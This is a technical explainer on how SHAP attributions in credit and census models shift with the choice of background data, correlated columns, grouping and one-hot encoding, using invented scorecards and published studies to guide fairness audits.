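The woman's and the man's attributions differ by 10 points in every row because the scorecard separates them by 10 points. The background only determines where zero lies between the two attributions. When 90 percent of the background is male, the average is close to what men get, so a woman's attribution is much larger than a man's. The size of each group's attribution is proportional to the other group's share of the background.

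The choice of background data also affects the ranking. Suppose the analyst explains the predictions for the same people who make up the background, and a share *p* of them are men. The mean absolute attribution for gender is then 20*p*(1 − *p*), which is 5 when the groups are equal in size and 1.8 when 90 percent are men. Suppose the scorecard also adds 6 points for a high income, which half of the applicants have in both populations. The mean absolute attribution for income is then 3 in both. Gender therefore ranks above income when the groups are equal in size and below it when 90 percent are men, although the bonus for men is 10 points in both cases. When the data include few women, a low rank for gender is little evidence of how the model treats them.

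Single-row backgrounds are the extreme case. The SHAP tutorial that ranks marital status first uses one row of median values. In a table where most people are men, the median person is a man, so under the invented scorecard every woman would get −10 and every man 0. Sarpong and Commey list an all-zeros row as a common reference. If the table codes women as 0 and men as 1, that row is a woman, so every man would get +10 and every woman 0. With an all-zeros reference, the coding determines which gender is the starting point, though it shouldn't.

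### The same person against different references

Merrick and Taly's 2019 census income case study shows how much the choice of background matters with real data. In it, a well-educated person gets a surprisingly low prediction of about 0.06. When the whole dataset is the background, the person's marital status has an average attribution of −0.10.

They then broke down that average by computing the person's attributions against individual reference rows and using k-means clustering to group references that produced similar attributions. The table gives three of the five features.

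| References | Share of data | Average prediction | Marital status | Education | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.21 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.47 | +0.01 |

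The model scores more than half of the references about as low as this person, so marital status explains almost nothing in those comparisons. Clusters 1 and 4 contain 38 percent of the data but contribute about 86 percent of the −0.10. When this person is compared with cluster 1, marital status accounts for nearly half of the shortfall in the prediction.

Education's overall attribution is only −0.01 because its effects against different clusters mostly cancel when weighted by cluster size. Education helps this person by 0.08 against cluster 4 but hurts by 0.15 against cluster 1 and by 0.47 against the small cluster 5. The overall attribution alone could make it look as if the model barely used education.

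The clustering algorithm grouped references by their attributions, so it was bound to find groups with different attributions, and the choice of five clusters was arbitrary. Merrick and Taly report the size and average prediction of each cluster but not how many of its members are married, which an auditor would want to know first. The study is good evidence that one average can combine very different comparisons, but it doesn't identify natural groups of people.

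They also tried an unrealistic background, drawing each value uniformly from the feature's whole range. Capital gains then received almost all of the attribution, −0.79, and marital status only −0.03. The person has no capital gains, and neither do more than 90 percent of the people in the data. But a number drawn uniformly from a wide range is almost never zero, so nearly every reference had a capital gain, and the average prediction rose to 0.82. The calculation is correct, but nobody would ask why this person scores lower than a population in which almost everyone has capital gains.

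### Comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones

People who ask for an explanation usually have some other outcome in mind. In a second case study, Merrick and Taly explained why a LendingClub borrower with a high income was rejected. The borrower's score, a predicted risk of default, was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts had a Shapley value of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a value of 0.00 after rounding.

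They then restricted the background to applications that the model would accept, whose average was 0.05. Recently opened accounts still came first, at 0.11, but credit score and income rose to 0.02 each and debt-to-income ratio to 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set would have concluded that those three features played no part in the rejection. Their values were lower in that set because its background contains many other rejected applicants, who have similar weaknesses.

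Switching the background data from all applicants to accepted ones can also make the attribution for a protected attribute larger in size. Under the scorecard that adds 10 points for men, suppose half of all applicants are men but 80 percent of accepted applicants are. A rejected woman's attribution for gender is −5 against all applicants and −8 against accepted ones. The second figure is larger partly because the scorecard itself affected who was accepted. It is still useful, since she wants to know what separates her from the people who got loans.

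In US lending, the choice of background data also matters legally. Lenders must either tell rejected applicants the specific reasons or tell them that they may ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its official interpretations describe more than one acceptable way to select those reasons. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), these include comparing the rejected applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and comparing the rejected applicant with all applicants.

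One study tested how much the reference group matters by simulating credit bureau data with six groups of features, such as past delinquency and revolving credit. It compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant according to the model's own trees. Switching between these methods changed the feature group with the largest attribution for 32 percent of the declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7 percent. So the choice between the two reference groups mattered more than the model's errors.

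Their worked example, chosen because the change was unusually large, is an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in the log-odds of default, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. (A contribution can exceed the whole gap when others offset it.) The similar applicants all had delinquencies too, but they used only 27 percent of their credit on average. Compared with them, delinquency's contribution fell to 0.61 and revolving credit's rose to 1.14. A lender would therefore cite late payments under the first calculation and heavy borrowing under the second.

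Sudjianto and Burakov note that neither reference policy follows from the Shapley rule. Their simulation has no protected attributes, but the same mechanism would apply to marital status. If the applicants most similar to an unmarried applicant are mostly unmarried too, that applicant's attribution for marital status will shrink when the lender switches to using them as references.

An earlier paper on the same problem, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), discusses choosing a reference with the best possible value on every predictor, or one that differs from the applicant on only some predictors. It adds that its method works with any reference point, which is mathematically correct but doesn't help in choosing one.

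### Whether dependence on other people is a flaw

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue in *VARSHAP* that SHAP is inherently flawed because changes in one part of the data can alter the explanation for someone whose own data are far from those changes. They call this global dependence.

Their demonstration uses three invented groups of patients and two measurements, *X*₁ and *X*₂. In the first dataset, everyone's outcome is *X*₁ + 0.2*X*₂. In the second, groups A and B keep that formula, but group C's outcome is *X*₁ − 0.05*X*₁*X*₂. They explained the prediction for one patient at the center of group A, where the model behaves the same way in both datasets. SHAP gave both measurements positive attributions in the first dataset. In the second, the attribution for *X*₁ was larger and the one for *X*₂ was negative. This happened both with neural networks trained on the data and with models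 that used the formulas directly, so training error wasn't the cause.

The efficiency axiom explains this result. Attributions have to add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the background. Here the model's predictions for group C are different, so the average changes and the attributions have to change too. An unchanged explanation of why this patient differs from patients in general would be wrong, because the model's predictions for patients in general have changed.

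Watson (2021) gives the general argument for this view in *Rational Shapley Values*. He holds that explanations may be more or less appropriate depending on who asks and why, so they are neither objective products of a model and a dataset nor all equally good. For example, a woman with an average credit score might want to know why it wasn't better than average, and a comparison with the whole population won't tell her.

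On this view, the fix for the example from Gajewski and colleagues is to change the background data. If the analyst wants to know what distinguishes this patient from others in group A, the references should come from group A. The formulas for the two datasets agree within that group, so the attributions should be the same for both in the versions with the formulas written in.

Their own solution is to drop the comparison with other people. VARSHAP adds random noise around the patient's own values and measures how much the model's output varies less when a feature is held still. It suits continuous measurements, for which "a slightly different value" makes sense, but it is a poor fit for gender or marital status:

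- The noise follows a bell curve, which produces values between and beyond the codes for the two genders. In one of their tests on real data, Gajewski and colleagues removed the only categorical column.
- For a linear model, the size of the attribution is the squared coefficient times the variance of the noise. Squaring removes the sign, so under the scorecard that favors men, women and men would get the same value.
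- They scale the noise to each feature's variance in the training data. For a gender column that variance is 0.25 when the groups are equal and 0.09 when 90 percent are men, so the attribution still depends on the population.

A benchmark compared eight method settings on three datasets by average rank, where lower is better. The best VARSHAP settings averaged 3.39, while KernelSHAP averaged 3.74 with a background sampled from the data and 4.86 with an all-zeros background. Changing KernelSHAP's background therefore changed the average rank about three times as much as switching from the better KernelSHAP setting to VARSHAP.

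Shapley values depend on the background data, and this dependence is best seen as part of the question being asked. Criticism of the dependence does apply to the way people commonly use SHAP, accepting whatever background is at hand and reading the output as a fact about one person.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting the background

An analyst can begin by writing down a specific question, such as why this applicant scored 52 rather than what a particular group scores. Merrick and Taly recommend starting with this kind of question because psychology research suggests that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If a student asks why an essay received a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that received an A−, not with every essay in the class.

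The sentence determines the rows. The table below shows this for the woman with a high income, using the first invented scorecard and the correlated population. Suppose applicants with at least 60 points are approved, which here means only men with high incomes.

| Why did she score 52 rather than ... | Background rows | Gender | Income | Gap to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what applicants score on average? | Everyone | −7.2 | +6.8 | −0.4 |
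| what men score? | Men | −14.4 | +4.0 | −10.4 |
| what people with high incomes score? | People with high incomes | −12.8 | 0 | −12.8 |
| what approved applicants score? | Approved applicants | −16.0 | 0 | −16.0 |
| what other women score? | Women | 0 | +9.6 | +9.6 |

All five rows are correct. An explanation for a rejected applicant would normally use the fourth. An audit for discrimination could use any of the first four, but not the last, which gives gender 0 whatever the model does. The same problem arises with any other feature the analyst holds constant. Watson notes that comparing a person only with people of similar age and income effectively sets the attributions for those features to zero. That is fine if she wants to exclude them, but the result is misleading when marital status is one of the matched features.

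The references should be complete rows from real people to whom the model applies. *RelShap* (2026) reports that drawing them from the training set or the full dataset makes a negligible difference if the two have the same distribution, and that the main danger is a shift between the reference population and the training data. Such shifts are routine in lending because lenders usually know repayment outcomes only for the loans they made, so a model's training rows may describe past borrowers rather than current applicants. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an earlier approval policy accepted 69 percent of applicants, whose default rate was 3.3 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for all applicants. If past approvals favored men, men would also make up a larger share of borrowers than of applicants, and using borrowers as the background would make women's attributions for gender larger.

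The next step is to repeat the calculation with two or three defensible backgrounds. For a protected attribute, a good set is all applicants, accepted applicants, and a background with equal numbers from each group. The last removes the effect of group size, which allows comparison between datasets with different shares of women. Each background should be large enough to keep sampling error small. Compressing a background into a few cluster centers also changes the quantity being estimated, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

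For each background, the analyst should look at the individual comparisons as well as their mean. Merrick and Taly explain a prediction of 210 bike rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. The hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60 percent of the single-reference comparisons, but its mean attribution was only 3 rentals because positive and negative attributions largely cancelled out. It added 140 rentals relative to one cluster of references and subtracted 247 relative to another. Merrick and Taly recommend checking at least the variance and the interquartile range before relying on a mean.

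Part of the spread for gender is predictable, because all references of the same gender give exactly 0, so it helps to set those aside and examine the rest. If the remaining values for women are all negative, the model consistently penalizes women, though the amount may vary. If some are positive and some negative, the model treats women better in some circumstances and worse in others, and a mean near zero would hide both effects.

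Finally, the analyst should publish all of the results and, for each background, state the number of rows, where they came from, the share of each protected group and the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey treat the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?" and argue that trustworthy use of attributions requires reporting the assumptions behind them. Disclosure also helps readers detect a manipulated background, which can substantially distort SHAP explanations, according to 2022 work by Laberge and colleagues cited in *RelShap*. Under the scorecard that adds 10 points for men, a lender that explained its rejections of women against a background of 90 percent women would report an attribution of −1 for gender. A reader who knew the background's composition could see that this was a tenth of the real penalty.

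## Checking for correlated columns

The marginal version of the calculation changes some columns and not others, which makes little sense when the columns describe the same fact. Census tables have many such columns. The income data used in the SHAP tutorials, for example, record each adult's sex, marital status and "relationship", which is their place in the household, such as husband, wife, own child or not in family. A husband is a married man, so the relationship column often determines the other two.

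When three columns contain much the same information, a model can use any of them. Its predictions may be the same whichever it uses, but the attributions will differ. If gender is one of those columns, it can rank at the top or bottom of a SHAP plot depending on which column the model learned to use.

### Measuring the overlap

The simplest check is a table that counts people by sex and relationship. For an invented sample of 1,000 adults, it might look like this:

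| Relationship | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 400 | 0 |
| Wife | 0 | 50 |
| Not in family | 150 | 120 |
| Own child | 90 | 70 |
| Other | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 670 | 330 |

The zeros matter most because the marginal version can still produce those combinations. When the software explains a woman's score and treats her sex as known and her relationship as unknown, it copies a relationship from a random person, which makes her a husband four times in ten. The same step makes a man a wife only one time in twenty. The explanations for women in this sample therefore depend much more on people who don't exist than the explanations for men do.

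Analysts often check for correlated columns with a correlation matrix, which can miss relationships that involve categorical columns. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists an average correlation of only 0.06 for the census income data, but that figure covers only the continuous columns, so it leaves out sex, marital status and relationship. For tables that mix column types, *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses the maximal information coefficient, which measures how strongly two columns are related, even when the relationship doesn't follow a straight line.

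Checking columns in pairs also misses cases where several columns together reveal a person's sex but no single column does. To catch these, an analyst can train a separate model to predict sex from all the other columns, an idea that Kumar and colleagues trace to Adler and colleagues. If that model predicts sex well, the model under audit could also be inferring sex, but only further tests can show whether it does.

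### Different weights, same predictions

Suppose a scorecard covers only married couples, and half the people are men. Its table has a sex column and a relationship column that always match, so every man is listed as a husband and every woman as a wife. Apart from any points that everyone gets, the two columns together give husbands 10 points and wives 0.

The scorecard could add 5 points for "man" and 5 for "husband", or add 30 for "man" and subtract 20 for "husband". Any two weights that sum to 10 give every real person the same score. Since half the people are men, a man's marginal attribution for each column is half its weight.

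| Weights for "man" and "husband" | Husband's score | Wife's score | Sex, for a man | Relationship, for a man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5 |
| 30 and −20 | 10 | 0 | +15 | −10 | +5 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| −10 and 20 | 10 | 0 | −5 | +10 | +5 |

The two Shapley values always sum to 5, his distance from the average score, but each can take almost any value. With weights of 30 on sex and −20 on being a husband, sex looks like the dominant feature and being a husband appears to count against him. With 0 and 10, sex drops out altogether. With −10 and 20, the scorecard appears to penalize men. Each person in the data gets the same score from all three scorecards.

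The conditional version gives 2.5 to each column in all four cases, because whichever column comes first accounts for the whole rise from 5 to 10. As with the moving company's models, an auditor can't use these values to distinguish the scorecard that ignores the sex column from the one that gives it 30 points.

When sex and relationship almost always match, training barely constrains how a model splits weight between them, because it only evaluates predictions on real rows. The split depends on the few people whose entries don't match. If there are 20 such people out of 10,000, the correlation between the columns is 0.996, and in a linear regression on these two columns the standard error of each weight is about 11 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Changing the outcomes of a few of those 20 people could move the two weights a long way in opposite directions, with very little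 effect on anyone else's score.

Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which narrows the choice. A ridge penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it favors the even split: 5 and 5 get a penalty of 50, while 30 and −20 get 1,300. A lasso penalty adds up the absolute values, which rules out 30 and −20 but gives 5 and 5 the same penalty as 10 and 0. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues got better gene rankings from an Elastic Net, which combines the two penalties, than from a lasso.

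Decision trees have no weights, but the same tie occurs when two columns offer an identical split. The software has to pick one, and it may take whichever comes first in the table. If each tree is built from a random subset of columns, a common setting, the credit is split between the two.

Columns that aren't exact copies can cause the same problem. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that under some kinds of dependence there is no fixed limit on how much the marginal attributions of two models can differ, even when the models make nearly the same predictions on the data. Conditional attributions can't diverge in this way. The researchers point out that this could be a problem for companies that retrain their models periodically, since the explanations may change while the predictions hardly do.

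### Rows that describe nobody

The weights of 30 and −20 produce large attributions because of the scores they give to people who don't exist:

| Row | Score with weights 5 and 5 | Score with weights 30 and −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, husband | 10 | 10 |
| Woman, wife | 0 | 0 |
| Man, wife (unrealistic) | 5 | 30 |
| Woman, husband (unrealistic) | 5 | −20 |

To explain a husband's score, the marginal version computes the expected score when only his sex is known. Half of the background people are wives, so half of the rows it scores describe a male wife. With weights of 30 for male and −20 for husband, the expected score is 20, the average of 10 and 30. When only "husband" is known, it is −5, the average of 10 and −20. Sex therefore adds 15 points whether it comes first (from 5 to 20) or second (from −5 to 10), although the scores of real people differ by at most 10.

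This is called extrapolation, which means the model makes predictions for rows unlike any in its training data. The marginal value of 15 can be defended as an accurate description of the scorecard, because changing only the sex field moves the score by 30. That would matter for an applicant with an unusual combination, perhaps caused by a clerical error, because the two scorecards would give that applicant scores 25 points apart. But as an explanation of an ordinary husband's score, 15 reflects behavior that was never tested against training data.

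A dishonest developer can also use extrapolation to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on a protected attribute when they score realistic rows but behave differently on the unrealistic rows that KernelSHAP generates. The explanations made the models look fair. Comparing the scores of real men and women would reveal discrimination that the attributions miss.

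Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, shows that the effect doesn't require strange weights. One column is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the other records whether that number is positive. The outcome rises along a line that becomes steeper above zero. Suppose the slope is 1 below zero and 2 above it, and take a person whose number is 2, so that the prediction is 4. Rozenfeld's formulas then give these attributions:

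| How the model extends to impossible rows | The number | Whether it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted equation, which continues the straight lines | 3.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree that splits on the positive/negative column first | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Decision tree that never uses the positive/negative column | 3.60 | 0 |

All three models give the same predictions for every row that can occur, apart from the small steps in a tree's predictions. Their Shapley values differ only because the models treat impossible rows differently, such as a negative number marked as positive.

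Some variants create even more unrealistic rows. If sex and relationship are both unknown, the usual marginal version copies them from the same person, so they match. The joint-marginal version draws each unknown column separately, so it can produce a female husband. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the problem worse, yet the analysts in its study rated the joint-marginal version the clearest of the variants they saw. The clarity of an explanation therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the rows behind it make sense.

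### Experiments on extrapolation

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) provided much of the early evidence that extrapolation distorts importance scores. The paper studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error rises. Permutation importance differs from a Shapley value, but shuffling creates the same kind of mismatched row. In the paper's example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

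The main simulation used synthetic data with ten features whose true weights were known. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, feature 6 had none, and features 7 to 10 had weights from 0.5 to 1.5. Linear models, random forests and neural networks were trained on 2,000 rows, and the process was repeated 50 times. When all the features were independent, the models ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, linear models still ranked the features correctly, but random forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9, which had a weight of 1.2.

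To find out why, they simulated a simpler case in which the outcome depended only on feature 1, while feature 2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. The random forest learned the right pattern where there were data. In the regions without data, where one feature was high and the other low, its predictions depended on both features, so shuffling the irrelevant one increased the error. The neural networks' predictions differed more from one another the farther the inputs were from the data.

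In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation and also tested SHAP directly. In the simulation, they calculated that if features 1 and 2 were each varied only within realistic limits, their importance should fall from 0.167 when the features are independent to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. With ordinary shuffling, importance did not fall this way for the linear model or the neural network, and it rose for the random forest. Their benchmark favors conditional methods by definition because it counts only what a column adds beyond the others, but the random forest's increase is harder to defend under any definition.

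The SHAP test used the Boston Housing data, which give 13 features and a house value, in thousands of dollars, for each of 506 areas. The average value is about 22.5. The models were a linear regression with a term for every pair of features, a neural network and a random forest. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the regression's SHAP value for the property tax rate was 448. Some of the rows used to calculate it had predictions of around −1,000, or minus one million dollars. SHAP values for highway access, which is closely related to the tax rate in these data, went as low as about −400. This looks like a larger version of the invented scorecard with weights of 30 and −20.

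The regression was also the most accurate of the three models on new data, with an R² of 0.92, so accuracy on real rows doesn't prevent absurd attributions. Borgonovo and colleagues found little effect for the random forest and the neural network. A random forest averages outcomes from its training rows, so it can't predict −1,000 for a house.

The two studies differ on which models are at risk. Linear models were safe in the simulation, where the true relationship was linear and the data were plentiful. They were the worst in the housing data, where the regression had to estimate 91 weights from about 400 training rows. An analyst therefore can't assume that any type of model is immune, but can easily check a model by plotting its predictions for all the rows that the SHAP calculation scores. Values far outside the range for real people are a clear warning. The absence of such values is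 weaker evidence that the model is safe, because an impossible person can get an ordinary score. For example, the scorecard with weights of 5 and 5 gives a female husband a 5.

### How copies of a column change the shares

Correlated columns also cause a problem that has nothing to do with extrapolation, which is that they split credit. Kumar and colleagues derive this for the conditional version. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and write *v* for how far the expected output rises above the average when certain features are known. Let *v*(A) = 4, *v*(B) = 6 and *v*(AB) = 6, so that A adds nothing once B is known. Each feature comes first in half of the orders:

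$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(6-6) = 2 \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(6) + \tfrac12(6-4) = 4$$

Now the analyst adds a column C that is an exact copy of B. There are six possible orders. A comes first in a third of them and contributes 4. In the rest, B or C has already arrived, so A contributes nothing. B comes first in a third of the orders and contributes 6. In one order out of six it comes after A but before C, and contributes 2. In the remaining half, C has arrived already and B adds nothing:

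$$\phi_A = \tfrac13(4) + \tfrac23(0) = 1.33 \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13(6) + \tfrac16(2) = 2.33$$

The model makes the same predictions as before, but A's value has fallen from 2 to 1.33 and B's from 4 to 2.33. The combined value of B and its copy C is 4.67, up from 4 for B alone, because at least one of them now comes before A in more of the orderings. If B is sex and C is a matching relationship column, sex gets 4 in an audit that leaves out relationship and 2.33 in one that includes it.

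Duplicate columns can also change the ranking, and they affect marginal Shapley values just as much. Suppose a scorecard adds 10 points for men and 18 for people with a high income. Half of the people are men, half have a high income, and gender and income are unrelated. The mean absolute attribution is then 5 for gender and 9 for income. If the developer adds two duplicates of the income column and training splits the 18 points evenly, each of the three columns carries 6 points and gets an attribution of 3. Gender now ranks first at 5, although income still contributes 9 in total.

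The reverse case, in which correlated columns hide the importance of sex, is more worrying in an audit. If sex were worth 9 points and training spread them evenly over sex, relationship and another column that reveals sex, each would get 3 and rank below an unrelated feature at 5. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that spreading credit over many dependent columns can push informative features to the bottom of the list while less useful independent ones rise. A low rank for gender is therefore unreliable unless the analyst has looked for other columns that share its credit.

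### Treating related columns as one player

The most direct remedy is to stop dividing credit among overlapping columns. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the ordinary Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single ones, so the columns in a group are either all known or all unknown.

When sex and relationship form one group in the married couples' scorecard, a husband gets +5 for the group whichever pair of weights the scorecard uses, in both the marginal and the conditional version. The software always copies the two columns from the same person, so it never creates a female husband. In Kumar and colleagues' example, grouping B with its copy restores the original answer, 2 for A and 4 for the group. When the three income columns form one group, income gets 9 and gender gets 5.

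Grouping also greatly reduces the computation required. Jullum and colleagues calculate that putting 50 features into 5 groups reduces it by a factor of more than 10 trillion. An analyst can often compute exact Shapley values for the groups when doing so for the individual columns would be impractical.

A common shortcut is to compute attributions for single columns and add them up within each group. For a linear model under the marginal version, this gives the right total, as in the table of four scorecards, but in general it doesn't. Jullum and colleagues prove that, under the conditional version, the sum equals the value computed for the group as a whole if the groups are independent of each other and the model adds up a separate contribution from each. Otherwise, the two can differ. In the example with copies, the sum is 4.67 and the group value is 4.

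The two main ways to group columns are by meaning, such as all the columns about a house's location, and by statistical dependence. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard and suggest trying several groupings. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's balance, credit limit and utilization (the balance divided by the limit) as one block, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. The relationship column is similarly linked to sex and marital status, since "husband" means a married man.

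Miroshnikov and colleagues group columns by clustering those that share information. They prove that if the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional versions give the same group values. If the groups are weakly dependent, the values are approximately equal. Groups of census columns won't be fully independent, since family position is related to age and working hours, but the two versions should differ less for groups than for single columns.

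Grouping has costs, and for a protected attribute they can be serious:

- It hides which column the model uses. A group value of 5 is the same for a scorecard that ignores sex and for one that gives it 30 points.
- It can mix protected attributes with legitimate ones. Grouping sex, marital status and relationship is fairly safe under US credit law, because both sex and marital status are protected. Putting marital status in a group with household income would make it impossible to tell whether the model was penalizing single people or people with low incomes.
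- It changes the competition. Ten financial columns in one group will tend to outrank a gender column standing alone, so a lender could push gender down the list just by grouping everything else. Publishing the values for single columns next to the group values makes this visible.

The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, is meant to avoid the loss of detail. It divides the credit among groups, then divides each group's share among its members. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends it when several signals belong to the same body of evidence, using a fraud classifier as its example. In the example with copies, it gives 2 to A and 2 to each copy of B. But it can't show which of two matching columns deserves the credit. The married couples' scorecard has only one group, so the marginal Owen values are the same as the ordinary marginal Shapley values, 15 and −10 for weights of 30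 and −20. The group's total is much more reliable than the split within it.

Tests that remove columns can also mislead when columns are correlated. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two identical indicators of a missed payment. Removing either one loses no information because the other remains, so each looks worthless even though the missed payment matters. Hooker and Mentch found that when they removed single columns and retrained, two features in their simulation looked less important as the correlation between them rose. They say the most reliable check they know is to remove correlated columns together and retrain the model.

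### Comparing the marginal and conditional versions

When grouping hides too much, an analyst can compute both interventional and conditional Shapley values for single columns and see where they disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes this comparison for its own auditing tool on four prediction tasks from US census data.

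For a man in the married couples' scorecard, the comparison would look like this:

| Weights for "man" and "husband" | Marginal, sex | Conditional, sex | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and −20 | +15 | +2.5 | Offsetting weights: look for a related column with a large attribution of the opposite sign |
| −10 and 20 | −5 | +2.5 | Offsetting weights, with the sign for sex reversed |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | +2.5 | Another column acting as a proxy for sex |
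| 5 and 5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | Nothing from this comparison, though each column shows only half of the pair's credit |

The last row shows the main limitation. Comparing the two versions reveals offsetting weights and proxies, but not credit that both versions split in the same way. The analyst needs the group value to detect that.

The conditional version is also hard to compute for census data. Olsen and Christensen tested a range of estimators on the census income data, with a boosted-tree model, 14 features and 30,000 training rows. They measured error as the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the expected output for each coalition. Even a perfect estimator would have some error on this measure, so the scores are useful only for comparing estimators.

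The marginal version, which ignores the dependence between columns, had an error of 0.041, while the best estimators had errors of about 0.026 to 0.030. Fitting a separate linear regression for each coalition gave an error of 0.043, worse than the marginal version. No estimator was best on all five datasets. The researchers advise choosing an estimator that resembles the model, such as a tree-based one for a model built from trees.

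For only 162 people, a pretrained neural network called TabPFN took about three days to run, and a slightly more accurate tree-based method took 35 days. Most analysts would have to cut the number of columns first, which is another reason to group columns.

Faster estimators exist, but the evidence for using them on protected attributes is thin. In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) treat the columns as jointly normal and sample fewer coalitions of highly correlated columns. They report more stable rankings than KernelSHAP on two small medical datasets, of 768 and 303 patients, and two synthetic ones. They also report that their estimates closely match KernelSHAP's, which is odd for a method meant to correct KernelSHAP's neglect of correlation. By default, their method fills in an unknown column with its expected value given the known ones. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, that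 value could be 0.6, which doesn't correspond to any real person.

Rozenfeld avoids unrealistic rows with a method that takes less computation, drawing the background only from people who have the same value in the correlated column as the person being explained. Rozenfeld tested this on about 680,000 French car insurance policies, in which a driver's age is strongly related to the "bonus-malus" score, a rating of claims history. Very young drivers rarely have the best scores, so Rozenfeld compared each driver only with others of the same age. The attributions for bonus-malus changed considerably, while those for the other features stayed about the same.

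Age then gets no attribution, just as a woman's gender gets none against a background of women. Rozenfeld gives age an attribution again by assuming that age influences the score and not the reverse. The attribution is the difference between the age group's average prediction and the overall average. In the married couples' scorecard, it is reasonable to say that sex determines whether a spouse is a husband or a wife. A man would then get +5 for sex and 0 for relationship, whatever the weights, even if the scorecard doesn't use the sex column. The +5 therefore measures how much men gain overall, not which column the points come from.

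## Checking the encoding, the output scale and the ranking

Developers often create overlapping columns by splitting one attribute, such as marital status, into several columns before training. How they split it, the unit in which the software measures predictions, and the way the software combines the attributions of many people all affect where the attribute appears in a SHAP ranking.

### One attribute in several columns

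Many models accept only numbers, so a developer must convert entries such as "married" and "divorced". One-hot encoding creates a column for each category, with 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. Dummy encoding leaves out one of these columns, because anyone with 0 in all the others must belong to the omitted category. In *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Alibi, eight categorical features of the census income data become 45 columns.

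The software then gives each column its own attribution. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* illustrates this with a medical model that has one column for smoker=yes and another for smoker=no. A non-smoker's explanation may attribute large shares of the low predicted risk both to smoker=no being 1 and to smoker=yes being 0, though these are the same fact. It may instead give nearly everything to one column and very little to the other.

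Gender works the same way. Suppose a scorecard gives men 10 points more than women, and half the applicants are men. If gender has two one-hot columns, the developer can get the same scores from any pair of weights that differ by 10, after adjusting the starting points.

| Weights for "man" and "woman" | "Man" column, for a man | "Woman" column, for a man | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
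| 10 and 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 5 and −5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5 | 5 |
| 20 and 10 | +10 | −5 | +5 | 15 |

To rank gender correctly, the analyst adds each person's signed attributions across the two columns, takes the absolute value, and then averages over people. This gives 5 for all three scorecards. Taking absolute values first gives 15 for the last one, because the −5 that should offset part of the +10 is added to it instead. This mistake can overstate an attribute's importance but never understate it. Leaving the columns unsummed can make gender look less important, because the credit is split between them, as it is between any overlapping columns. The second scorecard, for example, would show two bars of 2.5.

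A table can also encode the same fact twice. The census income data have an education column and an education-num column, which gives the same levels as numbers. Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, trained a random forest with both. Marital status ranked first at 0.066 and relationship second at 0.055, while education-num got 0.037 and education 0.026. Together, the two education columns could be worth up to 0.063, which would put education just behind marital status. Education does rank second in the Alibi tutorial, which uses only one education column. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, dropped education-num because it repeats education.

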